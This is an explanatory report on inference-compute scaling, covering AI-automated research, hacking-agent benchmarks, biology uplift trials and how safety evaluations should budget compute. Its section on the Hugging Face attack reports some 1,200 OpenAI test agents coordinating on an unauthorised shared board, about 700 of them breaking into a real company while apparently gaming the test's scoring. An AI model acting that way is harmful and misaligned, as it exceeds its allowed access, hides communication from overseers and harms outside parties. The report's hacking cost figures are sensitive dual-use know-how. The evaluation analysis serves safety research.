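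The researchers first collected 128 chains of thought per problem from each of four small Qwen3 models and recorded the answer each chain would have given after every 500 tokens. They could then test a controller on these records without running the models again. In each of five rounds, the agent read the code, scores and logs of earlier controllers and wrote a new one. The search took 160 minutes and cost $39.90. That figure seems to exclude the initial collection, which I estimate at about 230 million tokens for the 2024 AIME problems used in the search.

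On two newer sets of competition problems, the best controller at a low budget setting used about 69.5% fewer tokens than a vote among 64 attempts, with the same average accuracy. But accuracy rose by 4.3 points on one model and fell by 0.3 to 1.7 points on the other three. Compared with a vote that stops early under the Adaptive-Consistency rule, the controller used only about 35% fewer tokens on average, and it had no clear advantage on the two larger models.

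People also had to set up the problem carefully. In early trials, the agent wrote controllers with up to ten adjustable settings and tuned them too closely to the search problems, so the researchers allowed only one setting per controller. Without that rule, the controllers stopped too early, and average accuracy fell from 53.1% to 49.0%.

### What the companies report

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on the use of AI in its own research. It uses a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without any human involvement. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February 2026. "Leads" refers to AL4, where the model completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work is at or above AL3, where Claude does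 large parts of a task under close direction, and none is at AL5. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned levels of Claude's involvement. The two models may have shared a tendency to overrate it.

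The index also measures who does the work rather than how fast it gets done. If the 26% were a share of working time, and Claude did that part instantly, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. Claude's help with other tasks would add to this speedup, but time people spend supervising Claude would reduce it. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

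OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks, under human direction, that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully still needed human intervention.

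Other measures suggest very different speed-ups. The table combines METR's October estimate with figures collected in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | about 8 times as many |
| Productivity gain that Anthropic staff estimated for themselves | about 4-fold |
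| Productivity gain that technical workers in a METR survey estimated for themselves | 1.4- to 2-fold |
| Growth of Anthropic's capability scores since October 2025, compared with before | 1.9 times as fast |

At Anthropic, measures closer to actual research progress show smaller gains from AI. Engineers can merge more code without learning more, and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Anthropic found that there had been no sustained twofold acceleration, and METR's later estimate is just under twofold. If AI use caused about 80% of the acceleration, as METR guesses, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is a large effect, but less than half of what the staff's own estimate suggests.

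### Two rejected papers

Well-defined tasks with automatic scores leave out much of what researchers do, such as choosing a hypothesis and deciding when to give up on it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested these skills with "shadow evaluations". They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers, then asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. One question was about the personas language models adopt. The other was how a model that works with tables of data can detect that new data differ from what it has seen before. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model and a separate budget for experiments.

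The agents did all the engineering, including reviewing literature, running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty computing environments. Before the test, nine of the eleven colleagues who answered had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the experiments poorly justified and the writing hard to follow. One agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

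More inference compute would probably not have helped, because both agents left around 60% or more of their token budgets unused. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The agents had a separate copy of the model review their drafts, and it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that such a reviewer could provide a useful training signal, but both papers were bad, so we can't tell from this test whether it would recognise a good one.

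Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software gave similar results, so the failure wasn't specific to one model. Anthropic has released stronger models since. Nobody knows how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended in this way. If most progress comes from improving things that a program can score, agents could speed it up a lot even if they can't write a good paper.

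### Thinking or experimenting

A chip that runs an AI researcher can't run an experiment or train a model at the same time. Experiments have traditionally taken most of the compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute for experiments and other work that did not go directly into a released model, and the other 10% for final training runs. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of research compute used to run its internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much AI companies spend on running models for their own research.

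Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 units of compute a day, and each experiment takes 1 unit for an agent to plan and 9 units to run. The laboratory can do 100 experiments a day. If a better model can plan them with a tenth of the compute, it can do 110, which is only 10% more. If the agent instead thinks five times as long about each experiment, the laboratory can do only 71. The extra thinking is worthwhile only if the researchers learn at least 1.4 times as much from each experiment.

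Agents would depend less on experiments if they could find improvements by reasoning or in small tests. But small tests may not show an improvement's value, because many past improvements in training methods brought larger gains at larger scales. One study tried to estimate how well extra research labour can replace experimental compute, but its results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could measure this by randomly giving some teams more people and others more compute, or by asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff or twice the compute.

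### Could the process sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating even if a company stopped adding people and compute. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Better AI always helps research to some extent, but each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

Their calculation starts from the effort past progress has required. Algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability, has roughly tripled each year. Research effort, which includes people and compute, has grown at the same rate, so a steady pace of progress has required effort to grow as fast as efficiency. Gaining one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index takes about 15% more efficiency. A model that is one point better must therefore raise research effort by more than 15% for progress to accelerate without further inputs.

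The actual gain seems smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff estimated, it rose about 9% per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4).

The threshold is uncertain, however. The estimate that efficiency triples each year comes from research published in 2024, and a 2026 estimate is tenfold a year. If efficiency grew tenfold while research effort still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% gain. The gain per point may also have risen recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, it would be 19% per point, above even the original threshold.

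But 9% is probably too high for another reason. That figure assumes that a gain in staff productivity raises total research effort by the same amount, although much of that effort is compute. An older estimate puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour also accounts for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in staff productivity raises total effort by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. That is only 3% per point, or 6% if the whole gain came in the last eight points. Both are below the lower threshold of 7%, so the conclusion that the process is not yet self-sustaining is better supported than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests.

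This is compatible with METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled in speed. Anthropic has kept adding people and compute, and a company can move to a faster pace without accelerating further. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts because AI helps with some parts of the work more than others. For example, if a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, agents can at most double its speed, however many work on it. Cunningham and colleagues also think AI will probably first speed up progress on tasks with easy, reliable checks, such as programming and mathematics, while abilities that are harder to measure improve more slowly.

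## What does it change for cyberattacks and biological weapons?

An AI agent that attacks a computer system often finds out within seconds whether an attempt has worked, so it can make effective use of a large token budget. Work on a biological weapon depends on laboratory experiments, which can take days or weeks and require skilled people. There is now strong evidence that more inference compute makes AI models better at hacking, but hardly any evidence about its effect on biological risk.

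### Longer runs solve more hacking tasks

In March 2026, AISI and Irregular published a joint study of whether hacking agents benefit from unusually large inference budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* explains that many earlier models levelled off quickly because they lost track of their work and failed to recover from mistakes. Each organisation tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of its own private tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used software that condensed earlier text so the agents could keep going.

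Older and newer models both did better with larger token budgets, but the newer ones gained more, productively using 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluators typically allow. The agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. As usual, success rates rose with the logarithm of the token budget. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million, a gain of about 5 points per doubling.

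At the 50-million-token limit, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Costs stay this low because successful runs stop early, and because most tokens in a long run are earlier text that the model rereads, which companies usually charge much less for. Irregular's runs cost under $1 on average for easy tasks, up to $20 for most harder ones and almost $100 for a few.

The samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely. AISI also couldn't say exactly how much of the gain came from the models rather than the scaffold. But the older and newer models ran in the same type of scaffold, so the difference between them probably comes from the models.

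### When it is cheaper to start again

Irregular proposed measuring hacking ability by cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the budget for each attempt is very small, because nearly every attempt stops before it can succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra money goes to attempts that have already gone wrong.

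In this invented example, an attacker makes 100 runs. Two succeed at a cost of $2 each, 28 at $5, 10 at $10 and 5 at $20. The other 55 never succeed, and each costs the full spending limit the attacker sets.

| Limit per run | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 2 | $200 | $100 |
| $5 | 30 | $494 | $16 |
| $10 | 40 | $844 | $21 |
| $20 | 45 | $1,444 | $32 |

Raising the limit per run from $5 to $10 costs another $350 and brings 10 more successes, at $35 each. New runs with a $5 limit would cost about $16 per success, but only if a new run can succeed where an earlier one failed. If some targets always take more than $5, the attacker has to pay for longer runs.

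*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) measured the rising part of this curve on Cybench, a set of 39 challenges from hacking contests. Raising the spending limit for the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash from $0.80 to $2.10 per attempt increased its success rate from 76% to 86% and the cost per solved challenge from $1.03 to $1.45. On average, an additional solution cost about four and a half times as much as an earlier one.

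The best number of tokens to use per target therefore depends on what the attacker wants. With AISI's illustrative success rates, using 50 million tokens on one target gives a 30% chance of breaking in. Dividing the same tokens among 25 similar targets leads to 1.25 break-ins on average. A criminal who would accept any victim should make many short attempts, while a spy agency that wants one particular network has to make long ones.

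### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

Some targets require longer attempts. The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, has 32 steps spread over about 20 machines, and no model that AISI tested finished it with a limit below 30 million tokens. AISI has tried budgets of up to 100 million tokens and, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, says it expects larger budgets to improve results further.

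Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the whole attack in April 2026. A later version finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, and AISI later reported three. These rates are very uncertain because there were so few attempts. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. GPT-5.6 Sol has since done better than Anthropic's newer Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

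The Last Ones is a weakly defended network with a built-in attack route. AISI spent five months on a harder simulation, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no built-in route. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had broken into it without human help. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

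Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and $429. The newer model did the same job for about 40% of the price, so better training reduced the inference compute the attack needed. Large budgets still mattered, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used almost 30 times the 2.5 million tokens that AISI allows when it tracks progress over time.

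Several things made the simulation easier than a real attack. AISI tested the models without their usual safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. A configuration mistake also gave the agents more access at the start than AISI intended. But better software or a human expert could have improved the results, which AISI described as "a floor, not a ceiling" in a quote reported by The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

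The lack of a security team matters especially for large budgets, because a real attacker can't always keep trying. Suppose each attempt has a 30% chance of success and a 20% chance of alerting defenders, who then shut the attacker out for good, and that the attacker can otherwise try again. Even with no limit on attempts, the chance of eventually breaking in is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 60%. If the chance of detection falls to 5%, the chance of breaking in rises to 86%. Extra inference compute would help more if the agent could use it to stay hidden, but there is little sign yet of progress in that skill. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 52% on evading detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

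### Budgets that made little difference

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, January 2026) reports almost no benefit from raising the token limit. Government institutes from eight countries and the European Commission tested two unnamed models, E and F, on Cybench and on an easier set of hacking tasks called Intercode. Model E hit its limit of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts on Cybench, but doubling the limit hardly changed its success rate of roughly 10%. Both models had made nearly all their progress before 1 million tokens.

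The transcripts suggest that more tokens can fail to help because a model gets stuck repeating the same action. Model E took exactly the same action at least three times in a row in almost 29% of the attempts examined. Fresh attempts might have helped, since each model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on about half of the Intercode tasks.

These results fit AISI's account of earlier models, which also levelled off quickly. But because the models in the exercise are unnamed, outsiders can't check whether their age explains the difference. The exercise also stopped at 5 million tokens, a tenth of the budget that AISI and Irregular found useful.

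CyberGym-E2E makes this comparison with named models. The benchmark consists of 920 real security flaws in 139 open-source projects, and an agent has to find a flaw, show that it can trigger it and repair it. Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026), in *CyberGym-E2E*, varied the spending limit on the first 615 tasks:

| Limit per task | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro |
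|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 2.0% | 0.4% | 4.4% | 4.7% |
| $5 | 10.4% | 11.0% | 14.5% | 17.4% |
| $10 | 10.6% | 19.2% | 20.7% | 22.6% |
| No limit | – | 34.1% | – | – |

Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, gained almost nothing from the second $5. The other three models, released in November and December 2025, all kept improving. With no spending limit but a 90-minute time limit, Opus 4.5's success rate rose by 9 points between 30 and 60 minutes and by 11 between 60 and 90. Its gains did not shrink with time, although Shi and colleagues describe diminishing returns. Opus models cost more per token than the others, so a spending limit stops them sooner. Removing the limit raised the newer Opus 4.6 from 37.9% to 62.6% on the full set of tasks.

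A better use of compute also helped Sonnet 4.5. Shi and colleagues let it retry the tasks it had failed, with a summary of the first attempt and an explanation of what had gone wrong. Its overall success rate rose from 10.6% to 15.4%. An attacker would seldom get such a clear explanation.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating and the Hugging Face attack

Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's system for classifying dangerous capabilities. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra, which was still in development. When it released the model, OpenAI said that Astra met the threshold. According to OpenAI, this means that "with the right tools and access", the model can find unknown security flaws and new ways to exploit them in many well-protected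 systems, without a person guiding each step.

Irregular reached a slightly weaker conclusion from its own tests. It judged that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. AISI's later result with Zero Energy doesn't necessarily contradict this, since the two organisations used different targets and AISI's agents started with unintended access.

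In July, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents had already broken into a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR published its investigation in August. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed were isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board. About 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test scored them.

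No person ordered this attack, so estimates based on what criminals or states can afford leave out some of the risk. A company that gives hundreds of agents large budgets for a test also gives them the means to do harm if its controls fail. The incident is weaker evidence about inference scaling itself, because there was no comparable run with fewer agents to show how much their number and cooperation contributed.

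### What defenders can do with the same budget

Defenders can use the same models to attack their own systems first. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week project that did this on a test copy of the institute's research platform. Using under £150 in tokens, one model found a five-step attack that would let an ordinary user reach other users' data. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The whole project cost less than £1,000 in tokens.

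Checking the findings took much more effort than you would expect from the token bill. When models only read the source code, they reported the most serious-looking flaws, but many were harmless or already fixed elsewhere, and only AISI's most experienced engineers could tell which ones mattered. Agents that tested their ideas on the running system gave more useful results because they could verify whether an attack worked.

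Repairing a known flaw is easier for models than finding one. In CyberGym-E2E, Opus 4.5 patched 82% of flaws when given an input that triggered them, although Shi and colleagues warn that some patches treated only the symptom. A company still has to install each patch before an attacker finds the same flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now advises dealing with vulnerabilities within hours, not days.

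Extra compute seems to help much less once an attack has happened and defenders have to reconstruct it. Kassianik and colleagues tested this with records of simulated break-ins and official questions about them. Doubling DeepSeek V4 Flash's spending limit from $2.10 to $4.20 per question raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. The strongest models came close to their best results within about 20 tool calls. Success depended on choosing the right records to search. But the questions have been public for years, and some models could answer many of them without seeing the records, so the scores may partly reflect memory.

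Defenders have some advantages. They can examine their own code and repeat an attack as often as they like without being shut out. But an attacker needs only one flaw they missed, and small organisations may have nobody who can judge a long list of AI-generated warnings.

### What could different attackers afford?

In the AISI study of seven benchmarks discussed earlier, McFadyen and colleagues note that results at low budgets show what poorly funded attackers could do, while results at high budgets matter for well-funded ones. The table below uses invented budgets for three kinds of attacker to show how many runs each could buy at AISI's average of $10 for a hacking task and at GPT-6.2 Astra's median of $168 for Zero Energy.

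| Attacker | Budget | Runs at $10 | Runs at $168 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | $1,000 | 100 | 6 |
| Criminal group | $1 million | 100,000 | 6,000 |
| State | $100 million | 10 million | 600,000 |

Even an individual could afford several attacks on the scale of Zero Energy. The larger obstacle is getting access to a capable model that won't refuse. In Kassianik and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of 117 attempts at hacking challenges, and Claude Fable 5 refused all 117. DeepSeek V4 Flash refused none. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can also remove its safeguards.

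Open-weight models are weaker than closed ones, but the gap has narrowed. The Decoder reports that the best open-weight models trail closed models by four to five months on AISI's shorter hacking tasks, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. The gap is wider on simulated networks, where the open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*, AISI thinks open-weight models comparable to Astra may appear in 2027. Until then, attackers could try to make up for a weaker model with more inference compute. That should work for some tasks, but GPT-5.6 Sol's repeated failure on Zero Energy suggests it won't work for all.

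A criminal group can use its money to attack thousands of organisations at once and give up quickly on the difficult ones. It could also pay for a few very large efforts. OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on the Navier–Stokes problem. That many tokens would cost about $300,000 at the average price per token of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy. The true cost would probably be higher, because that average includes tokens the model reread, which cost less than tokens it wrote.

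States gain less from the extra money alone, because each additional dollar spent on the same target achieves less. But they can combine the money with expert hackers, stolen passwords and their own models without safeguards, and they can keep working on one valuable network for months. They also care more about staying hidden, which limits how many easily detected attempts they can make.

Real attacks are becoming more common, though it is unclear how much inference scaling contributes. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Some of that increase may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient and let them work on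 a larger scale, but not to change their goals much.

### Biological weapons

The best evidence on whether AI helps novices with laboratory work comes from a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (February 2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that model part of the work of producing a virus. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other only the internet. About four people (5.2%) in the group with language models completed the main series of tasks, compared with about five (6.6%) in the other group, so the trial found no sign that the models helped novices to finish.

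The group with language models showed some signs of a smaller benefit, doing better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues estimate that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. If that estimate were right and a project needed three such tasks in a row, completing it would be 1.4³, or about 2.7, times as likely. The trial was too small to rule out an effect of that size. Reliably detecting an increase in completion from 6% to 12% would have taken roughly 350 people in each group.

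The trial also did not measure the effect of inference compute, because it only compared people with and without language models. No public study of biological weapons seems to have compared people whose models had small and large token budgets. The trial used models from mid-2025, and there is no similar trial yet with the much stronger models of 2026.

Longer reasoning probably helps less with biological weapons than with hacking. A model can write better instructions if it reasons for longer, but a novice still has to carry them out, and much laboratory skill comes from practice. Feedback is also slow and incomplete. When an experiment fails, the model has only the information that the person noticed and reported, which may leave out the mistake that caused the failure. More reasoning can't replace the missing information, and may just produce a longer list of possible explanations, each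 of which takes another experiment to test.

These limits apply less to a group that already has trained scientists and a laboratory. Its members can carry out difficult instructions and give the model accurate results, so better analysis could save them some failed experiments. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) says that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But Anthropic judged that the model had not reached its CB-2 threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. Neither statement shows how much the risk depends on inference compute.

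If skill and equipment are the main obstacles to making biological weapons, extra inference compute would change the threat from states and well-funded groups more than from individuals. In hacking, by contrast, a few hundred dollars' worth of tokens can already replace much of the expertise an individual lacks. Researchers could test this directly for biology by giving people at different skill levels the same model with different token budgets and comparing their work on harmless laboratory tasks. The tokens would probably cost far less than the months of supervised laboratory time.

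## How much compute should tests for dangerous capabilities allow?

AI companies classify models by whether they cross set thresholds of dangerous capability. In November 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, "Critical" in cybersecurity, up from "High" for GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The rating affects which safeguards a model needs, so the company must decide whether the model crosses each threshold. But success rates rise with the token budget, so the same model may fall below a threshold with 2 million tokens per task and above it with 50 million.

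If a model's score is still rising when the test stops, the score is only a lower bound, as AISI points out. A success at a small budget shows that the model can do the task, but a failure may mean only that it ran out of tokens.

Small token budgets are still useful for comparing models. AISI says it limits its hacking tasks to 2.5 million tokens because models otherwise succeed too often for it to calculate time horizons (quoted in METR, 2026). But this limit can also hide what the best models could do for an attacker with more compute.

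### Brown's proposals

Noam Brown of OpenAI calls current safety tests "broken" in his Stanford lecture. He says their budget is usually under $100, while a determined state could easily spend $10 million on inference, 100,000 times as much. AISI's runs on Zero Energy cost a few hundred dollars each, which is more than his figure but still far below $10 million.

Brown proposes that evaluators plot performance against compute and project the curve to the amounts an attacker might spend. In his 2026 talk at the machine learning conference ICML, he also called for preparedness frameworks to be changed to account for realistic uses of very large inference budgets. Companies use these documents to set out which capabilities require which safeguards.

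Brown also sees expensive tests as an early warning, because a capability that costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year. But costs usually fall by at most tenfold a year. At that rate, the drop would take at least four years, so the warning may usually come earlier than he suggests.

### The dispute over Gemini 3 Deep Think

In early 2026, Google released a major upgrade to Deep Think, a "specialized reasoning mode" according to Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think*. The upgrade scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, but Google released it without its own model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's limitations and safety tests. Nathan Calvin of the AI policy group Encode objected that companies that disclose nothing escape the scrutiny that more open companies receive. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* covers the argument.

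Google had handled earlier versions differently. Its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) covered the previous generation separately. When Google first announced Gemini 3, in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, it promised safety testers access to Deep Think before subscribers got it. But Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) describes complaints in April 2025 that Google had released a model before its card.

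According to Mowshowitz, Google first made a statement that it had to correct. It then said that the upgrade's extra capability did not trigger the requirements of its safety framework, but that it had run additional safety tests anyway and would soon share them. Mowshowitz considered it unacceptable both to delay and to claim that no tests were required.

Brown disagreed with the critics. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he argued that anyone could already go far beyond Deep Think by running an available model in a scaffold that used even more inference compute. If companies measured what a model could do with, say, $1,000 of inference and a very good scaffold, they would probably find that releasing Deep Think didn't change the risk much compared with Gemini 3 Pro. He blamed frameworks written around 2023, before inference scaling worked well. That explanation is incomplete, because version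 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) came out seven months after o1.

Mowshowitz replied that Google should have run more tests in either case. If Deep Think's scaffold was no better than what outsiders could build, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with a similar scaffold from the start, and other companies should do the same with their models. If the scaffold was better, Deep Think needed its own tests. He added that much of the difficulty is working out how to use $1,000 of inference well. A product that does this for users gives the ability to people who couldn't have built the scaffold.

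Both sides had assumed that Deep Think was the existing model with more inference compute, but it turned out to run on a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. That model alone scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2, more than twice Gemini 3 Pro's score. Over 38 points of the improvement therefore came with the new model, and 7.5 with Deep Think. Brown's proposal also requires a new model to have its own tests, so this release is a poor example for his argument, though the argument may still be right.

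According to Mowshowitz, Google's later safety reports found that Deep Think looked no more dangerous than Gemini 3.1 Pro after accounting for its added cost. How reassuring this is depends on the attacker, because a state may easily afford a cost that would deter an individual.

OpenAI has a similar product, gpt-5-thinking-pro, which the *GPT-5* system card describes as a setting of gpt-5-thinking that uses parallel inference compute. The card focuses on the ordinary models and puts evaluations of the other models in an appendix.

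### Extrapolating from cheaper runs

AISI's hypothetical model, which succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, shows how Brown's projection would work. Going from 2 million to 50 million tokens takes log₂(25) ≈ 4.64 doublings, so the model gains 25 / 4.64 ≈ 5.4 points per doubling. A budget of 200 million tokens is two doublings larger, which gives

30 + 2 × 5.4 ≈ 41%.

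This assumes a straight line on a logarithmic axis, but other common curves pass through the same two points:

| Assumed curve | Success at 10 million tokens | Success at 200 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line on a logarithmic axis | 18% | 41% |
| S-shaped (logistic) curve | 13% | 51% |
| Power law | 12% | 65% |

An extra test at 10 million tokens might help rule out the straight line, but it could hardly distinguish between the other two, which differ by one point there and by 14 points at 200 million tokens. The model could also have plateaued, as models did on HealthBench, and would then stay at 30%.

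Chance adds more uncertainty. Suppose the evaluators ran the test 20 times at each budget and got one success at the smaller and six at the larger. Even if the straight line is right, the 95% range for the projection at 200 million tokens would be about 12% to 70%. With 200 runs at each budget, it would still be about 32% to 50%.

A projection can also miss a sudden success. No model completed The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens, so someone who tested at 2 million and 10 million would have seen no successes and projected none at any limit. Counting how many of the attack's 32 steps each agent completed would reveal some progress earlier, but an agent may get stuck at one hard step for a long time and then finish quickly.

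Evaluators can distort the slope if they make one long run with a limit of 50 million tokens and treat the agent's progress after 2 million as the result for a 2-million-token limit. METR points out that an agent that expects to work for a week may plan differently from one that expects to work for a day. An agent with 50 million tokens might start by exploring and have little to show after 2 million, which would make the gain from extra tokens look too large. METR recommends telling agents their budget and how their work will be scored, although nobody knows how much this matters in practice.

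Some behaviour may occur only in long runs. Brown gives the example of a model that works for months and can take in a trillion tokens at once. The only way to know for sure how it behaves after a month is to run it for a month. By then it may have built up mistaken notes or pursued a goal that nobody gave it. The number of agents also matters, since a test of a single agent could not have revealed the cooperation between agents in the Hugging Face attack.

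### Why not test at the full budget?

A test needs many runs, while an attacker may need only one success. Testing a model on 100 tasks, with five runs each, costs $500,000 at $1,000 per run. At $10 million per run, the total would be $5 billion. Evaluators can reserve the largest budgets for a few tasks, but then they learn less about how often the model succeeds.

Spending more money can't make a single long run much faster, because the agent has to take its steps in order. A three-month test that began when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 would have ended after its successor, GPT-6 Astra, was already in use. OpenAI would have had to delay GPT-5.6 by three months or release it before the test ended.

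Customers face the same mismatch. An agent that starts a three-month project in July may still be running on the older model in October, after doing more work than any test covered.

### What the companies' frameworks require

*The Inference Gap*, a paper presented at ICML in 2026, argues that safety tests at fixed inference budgets miss capabilities that emerge with longer reasoning, and that existing company policies don't address this. The claim about policies is too strong for Google, which promises in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) to "seek to apply appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" when it tests for dangerous capabilities. Google aims to assess the systems that people will probably build with the model, which is close to what Brown wants. But the passage gives no amount in tokens or dollars, so outsiders can't use it to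 tell whether a test was large enough to cover a later product such as Deep Think.

Google requires a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. A later version needs another full assessment only if it is meaningfully more capable and Google believes the increase could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. Google checks for such increases in capability when it finishes a round of post-training. A new mode that runs the same model for longer may involve no further training, so this check could miss it. Google also sets alert thresholds below its critical levels, to flag models that might reach a critical level before the next assessment. If Google makes that margin wide enough, it could account for some of the effect of larger compute budgets.

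OpenAI's framework treats any one-time test of a frontier model's capabilities as a lower bound, according to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. The framework also doesn't depend on legal limits on training compute, as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains, so OpenAI can put a model in a higher category even if its training compute hasn't changed. In August 2026, OpenAI was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

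According to METR, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 includes AI research tasks that a model passes by beating the score a person reached after a set time, such as 8 or 40 hours. This standard is easy to interpret, but whether a model passes still depends on how much compute it may use.

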